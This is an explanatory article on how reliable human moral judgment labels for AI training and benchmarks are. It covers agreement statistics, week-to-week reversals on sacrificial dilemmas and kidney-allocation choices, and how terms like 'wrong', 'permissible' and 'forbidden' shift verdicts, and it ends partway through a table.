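# How reliable are moral judgment labels? The effects of rewording, response format and retesting

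## What are moral judgment labels, and what makes them reliable?

A moral judgment label is a recorded human verdict on a case, such as "wrong" or 5 out of 7, that developers use to train or test an AI system. Raters, also called annotators, coders or participants, supply the verdicts. Usually, a rater reads a few lines about what somebody did, then answers a question by choosing from a set of options. The labels are reliable to the extent that repeating this process would produce the same ones.

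Suppose a shopper gets ten pounds too much in change, notices in the car park, and drives home with the money. A rater reads this on a Monday with the question "Was this wrong?" and clicks yes. The next Monday she reads the same description and question and clicks no. Later that morning she reads the description again, this time with the question "Was it permissible to keep the money?", and clicks no, so she has now labelled keeping the money as neither wrong nor permissible.

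Nothing about the shopper has changed. A dataset that allows one label for this case would hold whichever of Ruth's answers someone happened to collect. But Ruth hasn't necessarily made a mistake. She may have been in a sour mood the first time, or she may be torn. Or she may hear "permissible" as a question about the rules and "wrong" as a question about what this shopper did. In *Moral Judgments*, a review of the psychology, Malle (2021) treats these as different kinds of judgment, and allows that a generally forbidden act may not be morally wrong in a particular case if the person had a good enough reason. Malle also lists the various questions psychologists have asked under the name of moral judgment, including how "bad" an act is, whether it is "acceptable" or "appropriate", and how much blame the person deserves.

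### Where the labels go

Some labels train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as hateful and not hateful posts. Others train a reward model, which scores an AI assistant's answers. Developers then adjust the assistant towards answers that score well, so the raters' verdicts influence it indirectly. The rest go into benchmarks, fixed sets of test cases that score a model by how often its answers match the human ones. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, describe training data as "the totality of model supervision" and test data as the means by which a field measures its progress.

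Unreliable labels cause different problems in training and testing. In training, random errors partly cancel out over thousands of cases, but the model learns any consistent bias. In testing, a model that calls the shopper's act wrong is marked correct against Ruth's first label and incorrect against her second, even though its answer is the same. This inconsistency limits the score any model could be expected to reach, and that limit is called the noise ceiling.

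### Agreeing with oneself and with other people

Ruth's change of answer between Mondays concerns test-retest reliability, which is how closely the same people's answers to the same questions match on two occasions. Her change is a reversal because she switched sides. Moving from 6 to 5 on a seven-point wrongness scale would be a milder inconsistency. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar whose work on agreement is used throughout this subject, uses the term stability and describes it in *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti* in terms of a coder's inability to repeat the process.

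A person can also give inconsistent verdicts when asked in different ways. The term used in the question can shift the verdict, as "permissible" may have done for Ruth. Describing the same facts differently or switching from a yes-or-no response to a graded scale can also shift it.

Inter-rater agreement is how closely different people's labels for the same cases match. It is easy to measure, because several people only need to label the same cases once. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, call this reproducibility and rate it above stability as a test of whether data can be trusted. They were writing about content analysis, where trained observers record things like the tone of a newspaper article. The ranking is less certain for moral labels, because two careful people can understand a case in the same way and still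 judge it differently.

Content analysis also requires every observer to work from the same instructions. This sensible rule keeps the wording fixed, so if everyone was asked "Was this wrong?", the dataset doesn't show how they would have answered "Was this permissible?" A researcher has to test other wordings deliberately. Rahman and colleagues did something close to this. Their raters marked whether a tweet used derogatory or inciting language and which group it targeted, then answered directly whether it was hateful. The researchers could then check whether each rater's verdict was consistent with that rater's earlier answers.

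Raters can be perfectly consistent with themselves and still never agree with each other. Two raters with settled, opposite views on eating meat could give the same answers every week for a year and disagree every time. Two raters who toss a coin for every case would disagree on about half of them. Researchers who collect one answer per person would see disagreement either way, so they need repeated answers from the same people to tell lasting disagreement from passing inconsistency.

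### Reliable and wrong

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is perfectly reliable, but it isn't valid, because a valid reading matches what it is supposed to measure. The methodologists Edward Carmines and Richard Zeller, quoted in *Replicability. Politics and Poetics of Accountability, Validation and Legitimation*, give the example of a yardstick that is 40 inches long. Everyone measured with it comes out too short, and measuring them again gives the same result.

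Moral labels can fail in this way because the question draws out a different judgment from the one the researcher wanted. Malle gives the example of asking whether an accident was permissible. Permission applies to things people choose to do, so a rater may instead answer another question, such as how much the person is to blame. If a hundred raters all made the same substitution, their labels would agree but would not record what anyone thinks is permissible.

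Whether the verdict is morally right is another question. An owner can check a bathroom scale against a certified weight, but there is no such standard for judging the shopper and the ten pounds. Dataset builders can compare a label with the majority's answer or an expert's, but those are also human verdicts. Agreement doesn't prove a verdict right, because two observers may share a prejudice and both be mistaken, as Artstein and Poesio point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*.

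They still treat reliability as a precondition for validity. They say that if raters are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme doesn't suit the material. Moral cases may allow another explanation, which is that a rater is undecided and her wavering answer is a fair record of what she thinks.

### Counting agreement

Percent agreement is the share of cases on which two sets of labels match. The calculation is the same whether the sets come from two raters or from one rater on two occasions. Its weakness is that some labels match by chance, and how many do depends on the response format. Two people choosing at random will match about half the time on a yes-or-no question, but only about one time in seven on a seven-point scale. Agreement of 60% is therefore poor for yes-or-no answers but impressive for seven-point ratings.

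For graded answers, researchers often report a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line. Suppose Ruth rates four cases 1, 3, 4 and 5 for wrongness, and a week later rates them 3, 5, 6 and 7. The correlation is 1, even though every rating rose by two points. The textbook chapter *Reliability and measurement error* calls correlation coefficients "useless for assessing systematic error". That is a little severe if only the ranking of the cases matters, since Ruth's ranking didn't change, but it is fair if the ratings themselves are the labels.

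Cohen's kappa deals with luck. McHugh, in a guide to rater statistics for medical researchers, recounts the worry behind it: people who don't know the answer and merely guess will sometimes guess alike. The statistician Jacob Cohen subtracted that much agreement and asked how far the raters got with what remained:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is calculated from the proportion of items to which each rater gives each label. The two raters' proportions are multiplied for each label, and the results are added up. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

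If one rater marks none of 100 posts as hateful and the other marks one, they agree on 99 posts, so observed agreement is 0.99. The raters use "not hateful" with frequencies of 1.00 and 0.99, which multiply to 0.99, and "hateful" with frequencies of 0 and 0.01, which multiply to 0. Expected agreement is the sum of these products, which is also 0.99. Kappa is therefore (0.99 − 0.99) / (1 − 0.99), or 0, despite the 99% agreement.

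Critics have called this a paradox, but Artstein and Poesio defend it. When nearly every post is harmless, a rater who never reads the posts and always clicks "not hateful" will agree with almost anyone, so the test is whether raters agree on the rare category. In highly skewed data, kappa is close to the proportion of one rater's "hateful" posts that the other rater also marked as hateful. Here that is zero out of one. By contrast, the survey gives an example where two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. They agree on only 70, but they use both labels often, so expected agreement is 0.54 and kappa is about 0.35.

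The defence is sound but limited, because the kappa of 0 from these 100 posts depends on a single label. If the first rater had marked the same post as the second, kappa would have been 1, the highest possible value. Rahman and colleagues warn that kappas from different studies aren't comparable, because the value depends on how common each label is. Statisticians also still disagree about how to calculate expected agreement. Gwet's AC1, which uses a different rule for chance agreement, comes to 0.99 on the same 100 posts. A kappa is hard to interpret without the raw agreement and the label frequencies.

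Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, to graded scales and to datasets with missing labels. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It estimates chance disagreement from all the raters' labels pooled together, instead of from each rater's labels separately. On the 100 posts, alpha is also 0. Alpha can also weight disagreements by size, so that 5 against 6 counts less than 1 against 7. Hayes and Krippendorff illustrate this with five observers who rate newspaper articles on a four-step scale. Alpha is 0.48 if every mismatch counts the same and 0.76 if the steps are treated as ordered, because most of the mismatches were one step apart. Ruth's two weeks of ratings correlate perfectly, but their alpha is 0.45 when disagreements are weighted by size.

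The intraclass correlation is a similar measure for numerical ratings. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the cases. Hayes and Krippendorff note that it equals alpha when there are two raters and an evenly spaced scale. Other versions of the intraclass correlation can give quite different numbers for the same data. If one rater is harsher than the rest across the board, "absolute agreement" versions count this as disagreement, while "consistency" versions ignore it. Some versions measure the reliability of a single rater's scores, and others measure the reliability of the average of several raters' scores, which is normally higher.

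Standards differ on how high an agreement coefficient should be, and Artstein and Poesio call choosing a threshold "little more than a black art". One convention, common in medicine, counts 0.4 to 0.6 as moderate agreement and 0.6 to 0.8 as substantial. Content analysts have wanted more than 0.8 and accepted 0.67 to 0.8 only for tentative conclusions. Krippendorff came to regard even 0.8 as a low standard. A kappa of 0.65 can therefore count as substantial under the first convention but be too low even for tentative conclusions in content analysis.

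### The same people or different people

An experiment on wording can use either of two designs. In a within-subject design, the same people answer both versions of the question, and the researcher compares each person's two answers. In a between-subject design, the researcher randomly assigns each person to one version and compares the groups. Malle describes a between-subject experiment about a runaway train that will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one person. Some participants said whether diverting the train was permissible. Others learned what the person at the switch had decided and said whether that decision was morally wrong.

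Only a within-subject design, in which the same people answer both versions of a question, can count how many people reverse their judgment when the wording changes. Comparing the averages of separate groups shows only the net shift. Suppose 60% of one group call an act wrong and 60% of another group call it impermissible. If the same 100 people had answered both questions, those totals would be consistent with nobody changing sides or with 80 people changing, 40 in each direction. If the second figure were 45%, at least 15 of the 100 people would have to answer differently under the two wordings, but as many as 95 might.

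Within-subject designs also have problems. People remember their answers, and many like to look consistent, so asking again five minutes later probably understates how much the wording matters. Some will notice the changed word and guess what the researcher is testing. Waiting a week makes people less likely to remember their answers, but it also gives them time to waver. If Ruth says "wrong" one Monday and "permissible" the next, the new word may have changed her answer, or she may have changed it anyway, as she did with the shopper when the question stayed the same. Separating the two effects requires other raters who get the identical question both times.

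## How often do people change their verdict when they see the same case again?

Asked again after a week, about one person in seven switches sides on a hard moral dilemma, and about half change their rating at least a little. On easy cases, almost nobody changes. These figures come from a handful of studies, mostly about whether to kill one person to save others or which patient should get a donated kidney, so they cover a narrow range of the cases that get moral labels.

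### Sacrificial dilemmas a week apart

In a sacrificial dilemma, such as the runaway train case, causing one person's death would save several others. Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, gave five of these dilemmas to 122 adults in two sessions at least eight days apart. Participants answered yes or no to whether the sacrifice was appropriate. Each person's average across the five answers in one session correlated at 0.66 with their average in the other, which the researchers interpreted as high consistency.

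An average can hide changes in individual verdicts, though. Suppose Ruth judges the same five dilemmas two weeks in a row. She approves of the sacrifice in dilemmas 1 and 2 the first week, and in dilemmas 4 and 5 the second. She has changed four of her five verdicts, but her score is two out of five both times. Helzer and colleagues wanted to know whether some people are consistently more utilitarian (more willing to accept harm to one person for a greater total good) than others over time. An average is a sensible way to find that out, but it's much less useful to someone who wants Ruth's answer to dilemma 4 as a label.

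In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) looked at single cases. They recruited 461 mostly British people online and showed them six dilemmas. In one, a surgeon can kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Participants rated whether the person in the story should do it, from 1 ("definitely should") to 7 ("definitely should not"), with 4 labelled "neither". Six to eight days later, they rated the same dilemmas in the same order. Only the characters' names were different, to make the stories harder to recognise. After dropouts and failed attention checks, 288 people remained.

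In the table, a shift is any change in rating. A reversal is a shift from one side of the midpoint to the other, an adoption is a shift away from the midpoint, and a rejection is a shift to the midpoint.

| Dilemma | Correlation | Shifts | Reversals | Adoptions | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luring a shark towards one swimmer | 0.62 | 55% | 16% | 5% | 6% |
| Diverting gas towards one worker | 0.55 | 56% | 20% | 7% | 8% |
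| Pushing a man off a footbridge | 0.72 | 48% | 10% | 6% | 6% |
| Killing a patient for the organs | 0.61 | 30% | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| Killing a fellow hostage | 0.66 | 55% | 16% | 7% | 6% |
| Smothering a crying baby | 0.74 | 51% | 12% | 9% | 5% |
| Overall | 0.66 | 49% | 14% | 6% | 5% |

Reversals, adoptions and rejections add up to 25%, so about half of the shifts changed the verdict. The other half changed only its strength, such as from 6 to 7. Reversals moved the rating by an average of 3.56 points out of a possible six, and were seldom as small as a move from 3 to 5.

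The surgeon case has the fewest changes of every kind but the second-lowest correlation. Most people probably gave ratings close to "definitely should not". When ratings are that close together, there are few lasting differences between people, and a few large changes can lower the correlation. Kappa has a similar problem when a label is rare. The reversal column is more useful for judging whether a label would be the same next week.

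Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's average correlation of 0.66 is the same as Helzer's, but the match is closer to a coincidence than to the replication they describe, because their figure is for ratings of single cases and Helzer's is for an average over five. Averaging cancels out some of the wavering, so a five-case average should be steadier than a single rating. The correlation for any single dilemma in Helzer's study was therefore probably below 0.66. The yes-or-no format may explain part of this, since it doesn't record how strongly people lean either way.

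Reversals were spread across many participants, with 54% reversing on at least one dilemma and only 5% on three or more. If everyone had the same 14% chance of reversing on each dilemma, about 40% of people would never reverse, 40% would reverse once, 16% twice and 4% more often. The actual figures were 46%, 33%, 16% and 5%. This suggests that some people were slightly more prone to reversing than others, but a dataset builder couldn't eliminate reversals by removing a few careless raters.

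### Had people changed their minds for a reason?

People may have good reason to change their answer after a week of thinking about the surgeon case or arguing about it with a friend. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought their participants back for a third round six to eight days later, partly to see how often this had happened. The 241 people who gave usable answers were slightly more consistent than before. The average correlation between the second and third rounds was 0.74, while 43% of ratings shifted and 12% reversed.

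Most of these reversals didn't last, although a change of mind based on a reason usually should. People who reversed their verdict on a dilemma between the first two rounds had nearly five times the odds of reversing it later, compared with people who hadn't.

Nearly half of the participants told the researchers they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them outside the study, and 16% said they had changed their mind about at least one as a result. That 16% made about 17% of the shifts between the first two rounds and 19% of the reversals, so people who reported a change of mind changed their answers about as often as everyone else did.

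Scores on a test of open-minded thinking didn't predict who would change their verdict. Measures of reflection and of enjoying hard thinking were only weakly linked to reversals, and in opposite directions. Growing confidence doesn't explain the results either. Among the ratings that shifted in strength without changing the verdict, 45% became more extreme, about what we'd expect by chance.

These tests can't rule out that some people changed their verdicts through reasoning, because people are often poor judges of why they answered as they did, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge. They suggest that a better experiment would give people arguments against their verdicts between rounds. Still, reasoned changes would have to be a minority to fit the data. Other possible causes they list include tiredness, alcohol and a smelly bin next to the computer, but they didn't test any of these.

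### Questionnaires over months and years

Dilemmas about killing are designed to be hard, so ordinary moral opinions might be steadier. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks how far people agree with general statements, such as that hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person could do. It gives scores for five concerns: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) collected the retest results. In one study, 123 students took the questionnaire twice, 37 days apart on average, and the correlations between their first and second scores ranged from 0.68 for fairness to 0.82 for purity. In another, 137 mostly older adults retook it after a month, and the correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.75.

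Those 137 adults also filled in a different questionnaire, which treats morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, and their scores on it over the same month had correlations of 0.66 to 0.87. The same people were thus more consistent on one set of moral statements than on another, which makes it hard to give a single figure for the reliability of moral judgment. *Moral expansiveness short form* reports a correlation of 0.61 among 307 people after five weeks for a third questionnaire, on how widely people extend their moral concern. Most of these figures describe scores averaged over several statements, as Helzer's did over dilemmas. Such figures should be higher than those for single verdicts, but often they aren't.

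For single statements, Rehren reanalysed the answers of 127 people who took the Moral Foundations Questionnaire three times, with gaps of about two and a half years and then one year. Average reversal rates for the five concerns were 13% to 20% over the longer gap and 10% to 15% over the shorter one. For the dilemmas, the rate was already 14% after one week.

People apparently don't reverse their verdicts far more often after two and a half years than after a week. This suggests that much of the inconsistency appears within days, and doesn't come from slow changes of opinion. Such variation in one person's answers to the same case from one occasion to the next is called occasion noise. The comparison is loose, because the people and the questions were different. A study that retested the same cases after a week, a month and a year would be a much better test.

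Moral opinions seem to be at least as stable as other opinions. In five studies covering 19 topics, Luttrell and Togans (2021) found that the more people saw an attitude as a moral one, the more stable it was, even after allowing for how certain or ambivalent they were. The size of the effect varied by topic.

People judge a misdeed as less unethical if they have already read the same description of it. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) found this across seven experiments with 3,301 participants. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) found the same effect outside the laboratory. They texted headlines about corporate wrongdoing to 607 American adults, who after 15 days rated those wrongdoings as less unethical than new ones. The first round of a retest can therefore make ratings in the second round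 more lenient. If everyone's ratings softened by the same amount, the correlation between rounds wouldn't show it, just as it didn't show the two-point rise in Ruth's ratings.

### The same kidney patients, up to twenty times

Two or three answers per person are too few to show how erratic one rater is on one case. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) collected up to twenty answers per person to the same case. Participants saw pairs of fictional patients and chose which one should get the only available kidney. AI researchers often use this kind of choice between two options to learn people's moral preferences. Each session had 60 pairs, and there were up to ten sessions over two weeks.

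Six of the pairs appeared once in every session of Study One and twice in every session of Study Two. The researchers shuffled which patient appeared on the left and the order of the patients' features, so that people would be less likely to recognise a pair. Some changes of answer may therefore be due to the new layout rather than the passing of time.

Half of the repeated pairs were meant to be easy and the other half to divide people. In one hard pair from Study Two, Patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent, had waited five years and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited three years, was obese and would be able to work twice as many hours as A afterwards. Participants chose A 53% of the time.

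Boerstler and colleagues define a person's stability on a pair as the share of times the person gave their more common answer. In Study Two, stability averaged just over 99% on the easy pairs and 86% to 88% on the hard ones. Individual scores ranged from 50%, the lowest possible value, to 100%. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any of the six pairs. In Study One, only one pair really divided people, and stability on it was 90%.

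Mouse slips are unlikely to explain the changed answers. In Study Two, participants had to confirm each choice before moving on, and on the repeated pairs they went back to correct themselves less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't explain the changes either. On the hard pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer (a median of 8 seconds, compared with 6). The amount of information also mattered little. One of the easy pairs differed on all five features, as the hard pairs did, and its stability was still 99%.

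Stability did depend on how close the choice was for that particular person. The researchers used a statistical model, the Bradley-Terry model, to estimate from each person's choices how much weight they gave to each feature. They then used those weights to calculate how far apart the two patients were for that person. On the hard pairs, answers were less stable when the patients were closer together (the correlation between distance and stability was 0.43). This is a problem for anyone training a model on such answers, because close choices are the most informative about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

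In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger version, with eight features per patient and up to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The pairs where nearly every feature favoured one patient were the most stable. Participants were again less stable on close calls, and somewhat less stable when they took longer. The method may partly produce the link with close calls, because erratic answers lead to small estimated weights, which make every pair look close. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this by scaling everyone's weights to the same overall size.

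All of these results come from people who kept coming back. Boerstler and colleagues analysed data from 19 of the 30 people they recruited for Study One and 52 of the 82 for Study Two. Keswani and colleagues started with 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. People who drop out or fail attention checks are probably less careful than those who stay, so a typical rater, hired once to label a batch of cases, may well be less consistent than the people in these studies.

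### What 86% stability means for a single label

It is tempting to line up the two sets of results. In the dilemma study 14% of ratings reversed, and on the hard kidney pairs people departed from their usual answer about 14% of the time. These are different quantities. A retest compares one occasion with another, and either answer could be the unusual one. If a person gives the usual answer 86% of the time, and each occasion is independent of the others, two answers match when both are usual or both are unusual:

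0.86² + 0.14² = 0.74 + 0.02 = 0.76

So that person's two answers would differ about 24% of the time. A group that averages 86% would be a bit more consistent. Suppose half the group always give the same answer and the other half give their usual answer 72% of the time. The average is still 86%, but the first half match themselves 100% of the time and the second half about 60%, which makes 80% overall. Stability varied about this much in Study Two, so 80% is a fair estimate for the hard pairs. If a dataset held one label per person for a hard pair, roughly a fifth of the labels would change on a second try, compared with one or two in a hundred for an easy pair.

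The rate of one fifth in the kidney study is higher than the 14% of dilemma ratings that reversed, but the kidney study had no "neither" option, so participants who were undecided had to pick a side.

The stability measure also overstates consistency when people see a case only a few times. Someone who chose between two options by coin toss six times would give their more common answer about 66% of the time on average, even though any two of their answers would match only half the time. Keswani's participants with three sessions saw each repeated pair six times, so the true rate of inconsistency was probably somewhat higher than the 6% to 20% reported.

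### Training a model on people who waver

People could change how they weigh the patients in general, as well as their answers to repeated pairs. To test for this, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. In Study Two, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80% of pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73%. Models of an artificial participant who always followed one fixed rule agreed on only 89%, so some of the disagreement comes from training each model on just 60 choices.

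The researchers were surprised that people agreed with themselves only about six points more than with others. The true gap is probably larger, because the models used to compare a person with themselves were each trained on one session, while the models used to compare different people were trained on all of each person's sessions. Models trained on less data make more errors, and those errors can make people look less consistent than they are.

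Keswani and colleagues similarly corrected for chance agreement, much as kappa does. They then divided their participants into four groups by splitting them at the median on two measures: the stability of their answers to the repeated pairs and the stability of their session models.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Session models | People | How they weighed the patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features, and relied more and more on the most important one |
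| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then narrowed them down |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, and kept changing their importance |

A median split classes about half of the participants as unstable however consistent everybody is, so the group sizes don't show how common instability is. The descriptions of the groups are more useful. The 55 people in the third group seem to have had a settled way of weighing the patients but still wavered on particular pairs, perhaps because weighing many factors at once makes more of the choices close.

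The researchers then trained models to predict each person's choices. For neural networks trained on one person at a time, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the group that was unstable on both measures than in the group that was stable on both. They also trained GPT-2, a small, early language model, on everyone's pooled choices. The gap was only 5 points for this model, but it was less accurate than the individual networks for all four groups.

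Some of this extra error comes from the noise ceiling rather than bad training, because the researchers scored each model against other answers from the same person, whose answers varied.

Some participants also seem to have changed how they weighed the patients. In the group that was unstable on both measures, models trained on the first, third or fourth session became less accurate as participants answered more questions after that session. Occasion noise alone would make a model just as inaccurate the next day as the next week. These participants may have been working out what they thought or getting bored, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which.

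## Does it matter whether people are asked what is wrong, permissible or forbidden?

Changing the term in a moral question usually moves the average answer only a little, but some changes move it by 15 or 20 percentage points and lead people to give contradictory answers.

Logically, an act is permissible exactly when it isn't forbidden, and an act that somebody ought to do must be permissible. When there are only two options, one is obligatory exactly when the other is impermissible. "Wrong" seems to mean "not permissible". If people's answers followed these rules, a dataset builder could ask any of these questions and convert the answers later.

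Ruth broke the rules when she said that keeping the extra change was neither wrong nor permissible. She has plenty of company.

### Refusing to forbid and refusing to allow

In an experiment published in 1941, the survey researcher Donald Rugg asked one group of Americans whether the country should allow public speeches against democracy, and another group whether it should forbid them. As Klein, Ratliff and colleagues recount in *Investigating variation in replicability* (2014), 62% of the first group would not allow the speeches, but only 46% of the second group would forbid them. If 100 people had answered both questions in these proportions, at least 16 would have opposed both allowing and forbidding the speeches.

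Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in 36 samples, as part of a test of 13 psychological effects with 6,344 participants. They found a larger asymmetry than Rugg had, and it was among the largest of the 13 effects, although its size varied a good deal between samples.

Results on other topics are less consistent. In *Wording Effects in Survey Research* (1999), the linguist Bregje Holleman combined the results of all the forbid/allow research since 1940. People were generally more likely to answer "no, not forbid" than "yes, allow". The effect was large on average but varied widely. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013), in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*, note that some studies find the opposite.

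The usual explanation for why some people say no to both questions is that both verbs sound extreme. Someone who finds a speech distasteful but wouldn't send the police to stop it says no to "forbid" because it sounds too harsh, and no to "allow" because it sounds too much like approval. Holleman tested this explanation in ten experiments, reported in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006), and found that it was only part of the answer. The options in an "allow" question also have vaguer meanings, so people with similar attitudes use them less consistently. She concluded that both questions measure the same attitude, and that the asymmetry arises when people translate that attitude into a yes or a no.

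Researchers have to work out any correction for a particular pair of terms, because there is no general leaning towards "no" that they could subtract. For word pairs other than forbid and allow, earlier studies more often found a leaning towards "yes". Kamoen and colleagues then ran twelve experiments in which people rated texts with 13 pairs of opposites, and found a leaning towards "no" that held across the experiments for only five pairs. For instance, readers judged a text about 0.6 points more personal, on a scale of roughly seven points, when asked how impersonal it was than when asked how personal it was.

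The effect of a wording change may also have to be measured separately in each country. In a classic American experiment, published in 1981, researchers asked people whether someone should be allowed to make a speech against religion. Support was 65.8% when the question used the phrase "allowed to speak" and 71.7% when it used "allowed the freedom to speak". Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, repeated this with 23,370 people in eleven countries. The extra words raised support by 2.8 points in the United States, and by 3.5 to 8 points in samples from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Taiwan. The researchers found no reliable effect in France, Britain or the four Nordic countries in the study.

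Silber and colleagues argue that the wording has an effect where people prize freedom, and they found larger effects in countries where survey respondents attached more importance to freedom. That analysis covered only eight countries, so it is suggestive at best. They also checked whether each country's national anthem mentions freedom. Sweden's does, but the wording made no reliable difference there. It is better established that a wording effect measured in one country may be absent in another. The countries still ranked in much the same order under both versions, with support under one correlating at 0.90 with support under the other.

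### Fifteen cases and four adjectives

Surveys about free speech are quite different from judgments of what a particular person did. Malle cites two experiments that compared moral terms directly and reached conflicting conclusions.

In the first study, 740 American adults read 15 short cases, including runaway trains, consensual incest, a drunk driver who may or may not hit someone, money taken from a lost wallet, and a messy eater. After each case, they rated their agreement with a statement such as "turning the train was wrong" from 1 to 9. The researchers randomly assigned each person one adjective for all 15 cases: wrong, inappropriate, forbidden or blameworthy. Half the participants saw "morally" before the adjective.

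These were the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning harsher judgments:

| Cases | Wrong | Inappropriate | Forbidden | Blameworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 5.81 | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.45 |
| Victimless taboos | 6.17 | 6.31 | 6.17 | 5.60 |
| Disgusting eating | 4.00 | 4.10 | 3.41 | 3.42 |

The largest gap across all 15 cases is about a third of a point on a nine-point scale. The choice of adjective had an effect size of 0.019 (generalised eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for), and "morally" had one of 0.008. Changing the order of the cases within each group had a larger effect, 0.040. The researchers found no effect of adjective or adverb on the cases about deception, theft, sex in public or drunk driving.

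They concluded that wording doesn't undermine research on moral judgment, partly because changing the word never moved ratings of taboos and disgusting eating across the midpoint of the scale. The word affected how strongly people condemned an act but didn't turn condemnation into acceptance.

That is true of the averages for each group of cases, but one case is an exception. When someone ate disgustingly in public, the average rating was 5.52 without "morally" and 4.44 with it, on opposite sides of the midpoint. This makes sense, since slurping in a restaurant can be inappropriate without being morally inappropriate. It is also a problem for anyone collecting labels on everyday behaviour, where manners and morals are mixed. Because different people rated each version, the averages can't show how many individuals would have switched sides.

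### What one should do, and what one may do

In the second experiment, 660 online participants each judged three versions of a sacrificial dilemma. The sacrifice was legal in one version and carried a four-year jail sentence in another, and the third version didn't mention the law. Participants judged each version on seven-point scales using six terms, in random order: wrongness, blame, impermissibility, unacceptability, whether the person should make the sacrifice, and whether it was the best action.

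People condemned the sacrifice more when asked whether the person should do it, or whether it was best, than when asked about it using any of the other four terms. Across all six terms, average condemnation was 3.35 when the act was described as legal, 3.90 when the law wasn't mentioned and 4.37 when the act was described as a crime. The legal information accounted for 3.1% of the variation in impermissibility ratings, compared with 1.5% to 1.8% for the other terms. The researchers took this as a sign that "impermissible" makes people think about rules and laws, and concluded that moral terms are not interchangeable.

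The two experiments' results conflict less than their conclusions do. The first didn't include questions about what someone should do, which produced the clearest differences in the second. The second used only sacrificial dilemmas, so it couldn't show whether a term matters more for bad manners than for killing. The researchers in the first experiment also treated a small effect as negligible if it didn't reverse the average judgment, while those in the second considered a reliable difference enough to reject the idea that the terms are synonyms. Someone pooling thousands of ratings could treat the difference between "wrong" and "inappropriate" as negligible without doing the same for "wrong" and "should".

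The legal result is also less robust than it seems. When the researchers repeated their analysis with dilemmas rather than participants as the units, the extra sensitivity of "impermissible" was no longer statistically significant. Malle's review says the experiment found no difference in average ratings even for "should", which contradicts what the researchers reported.

They attribute the harsher answers to concern for reputation, since people don't want to look cold and calculating, and asking about the best action draws attention to the calculation. A simpler possible explanation is that "should" sets a higher bar than "may". Someone can consistently think that a surgeon may stay late to see one more patient but deny that she should. Gold, Colman and Pulford (2014), in *Cultural differences in responses to real-life and hypothetical trolley problems*, similarly point out that a person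 can judge an act morally permissible and still think one shouldn't do it, for non-moral reasons.

The reverse would be much stranger, because nobody should do what isn't permissible. Yet Gold, Pulford and Colman (2015), as cited in the paper on the second experiment, found that more people thought a trolley should be diverted than thought it permissible to divert it. If that is right, some people think both that the trolley should be diverted and that diverting it is not permissible.

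It is unclear whether this experiment included a question about what one should do. The stakes were real: participants could intervene so that one child in a Ugandan orphanage, rather than five, lost a meal. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, the same three researchers later reported that what participants did differed from what they judged permissible, but they didn't mention a question about what one should do. People can consistently believe an act is impermissible and still do it, and they often do, so the finding is weak evidence that judgments of what one should do differ from judgments of what is permissible in this direction.

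### Obligatory or impermissible?

*Reasons-based moral judgment and the erotetic theory* (Koralus and Alfano, 2016) provides better evidence of contradictory answers. Its first experiment used the crying-baby dilemma, in which Jane must either keep her hand over her baby's mouth, which will smother the child, or take it away, which will lead soldiers to the hidden townspeople. One group chose which action was morally obligatory, and the other chose which was morally impermissible. Since Jane has only two options, a person who thinks she must keep her hand there should also think she mustn't remove it.

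About 74% said keeping the hand in place was obligatory, but 53% said removing it was impermissible. If the same people answered both questions in these proportions, at least a fifth of them would contradict themselves.

Koralus and Alfano think the case description contributes to the effect, as well as the term. The considerations they listed for smothering the baby included strong reasons in favour (it saves the townspeople) and against (it kills her own child), while those for removing the hand were bland. People notice the reasons in favour when they look for something obligatory, and the reasons against when they look for something impermissible. Using a reason against one option as support for the other takes an extra step, which many people skip. The same thing happens outside ethics. In an older experiment on child custody, 64% of one group would award custody to a parent with striking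 strengths and weaknesses, and 55% of another group would deny that parent custody.

If this is the cause, the gap should shrink when the lists are gone. Koralus and Alfano tested this with six dilemmas and 1,329 people. These are the gaps between the share who called one option obligatory and the share who called the alternative impermissible, in percentage points:

| Dilemma | With listed reasons | Without |
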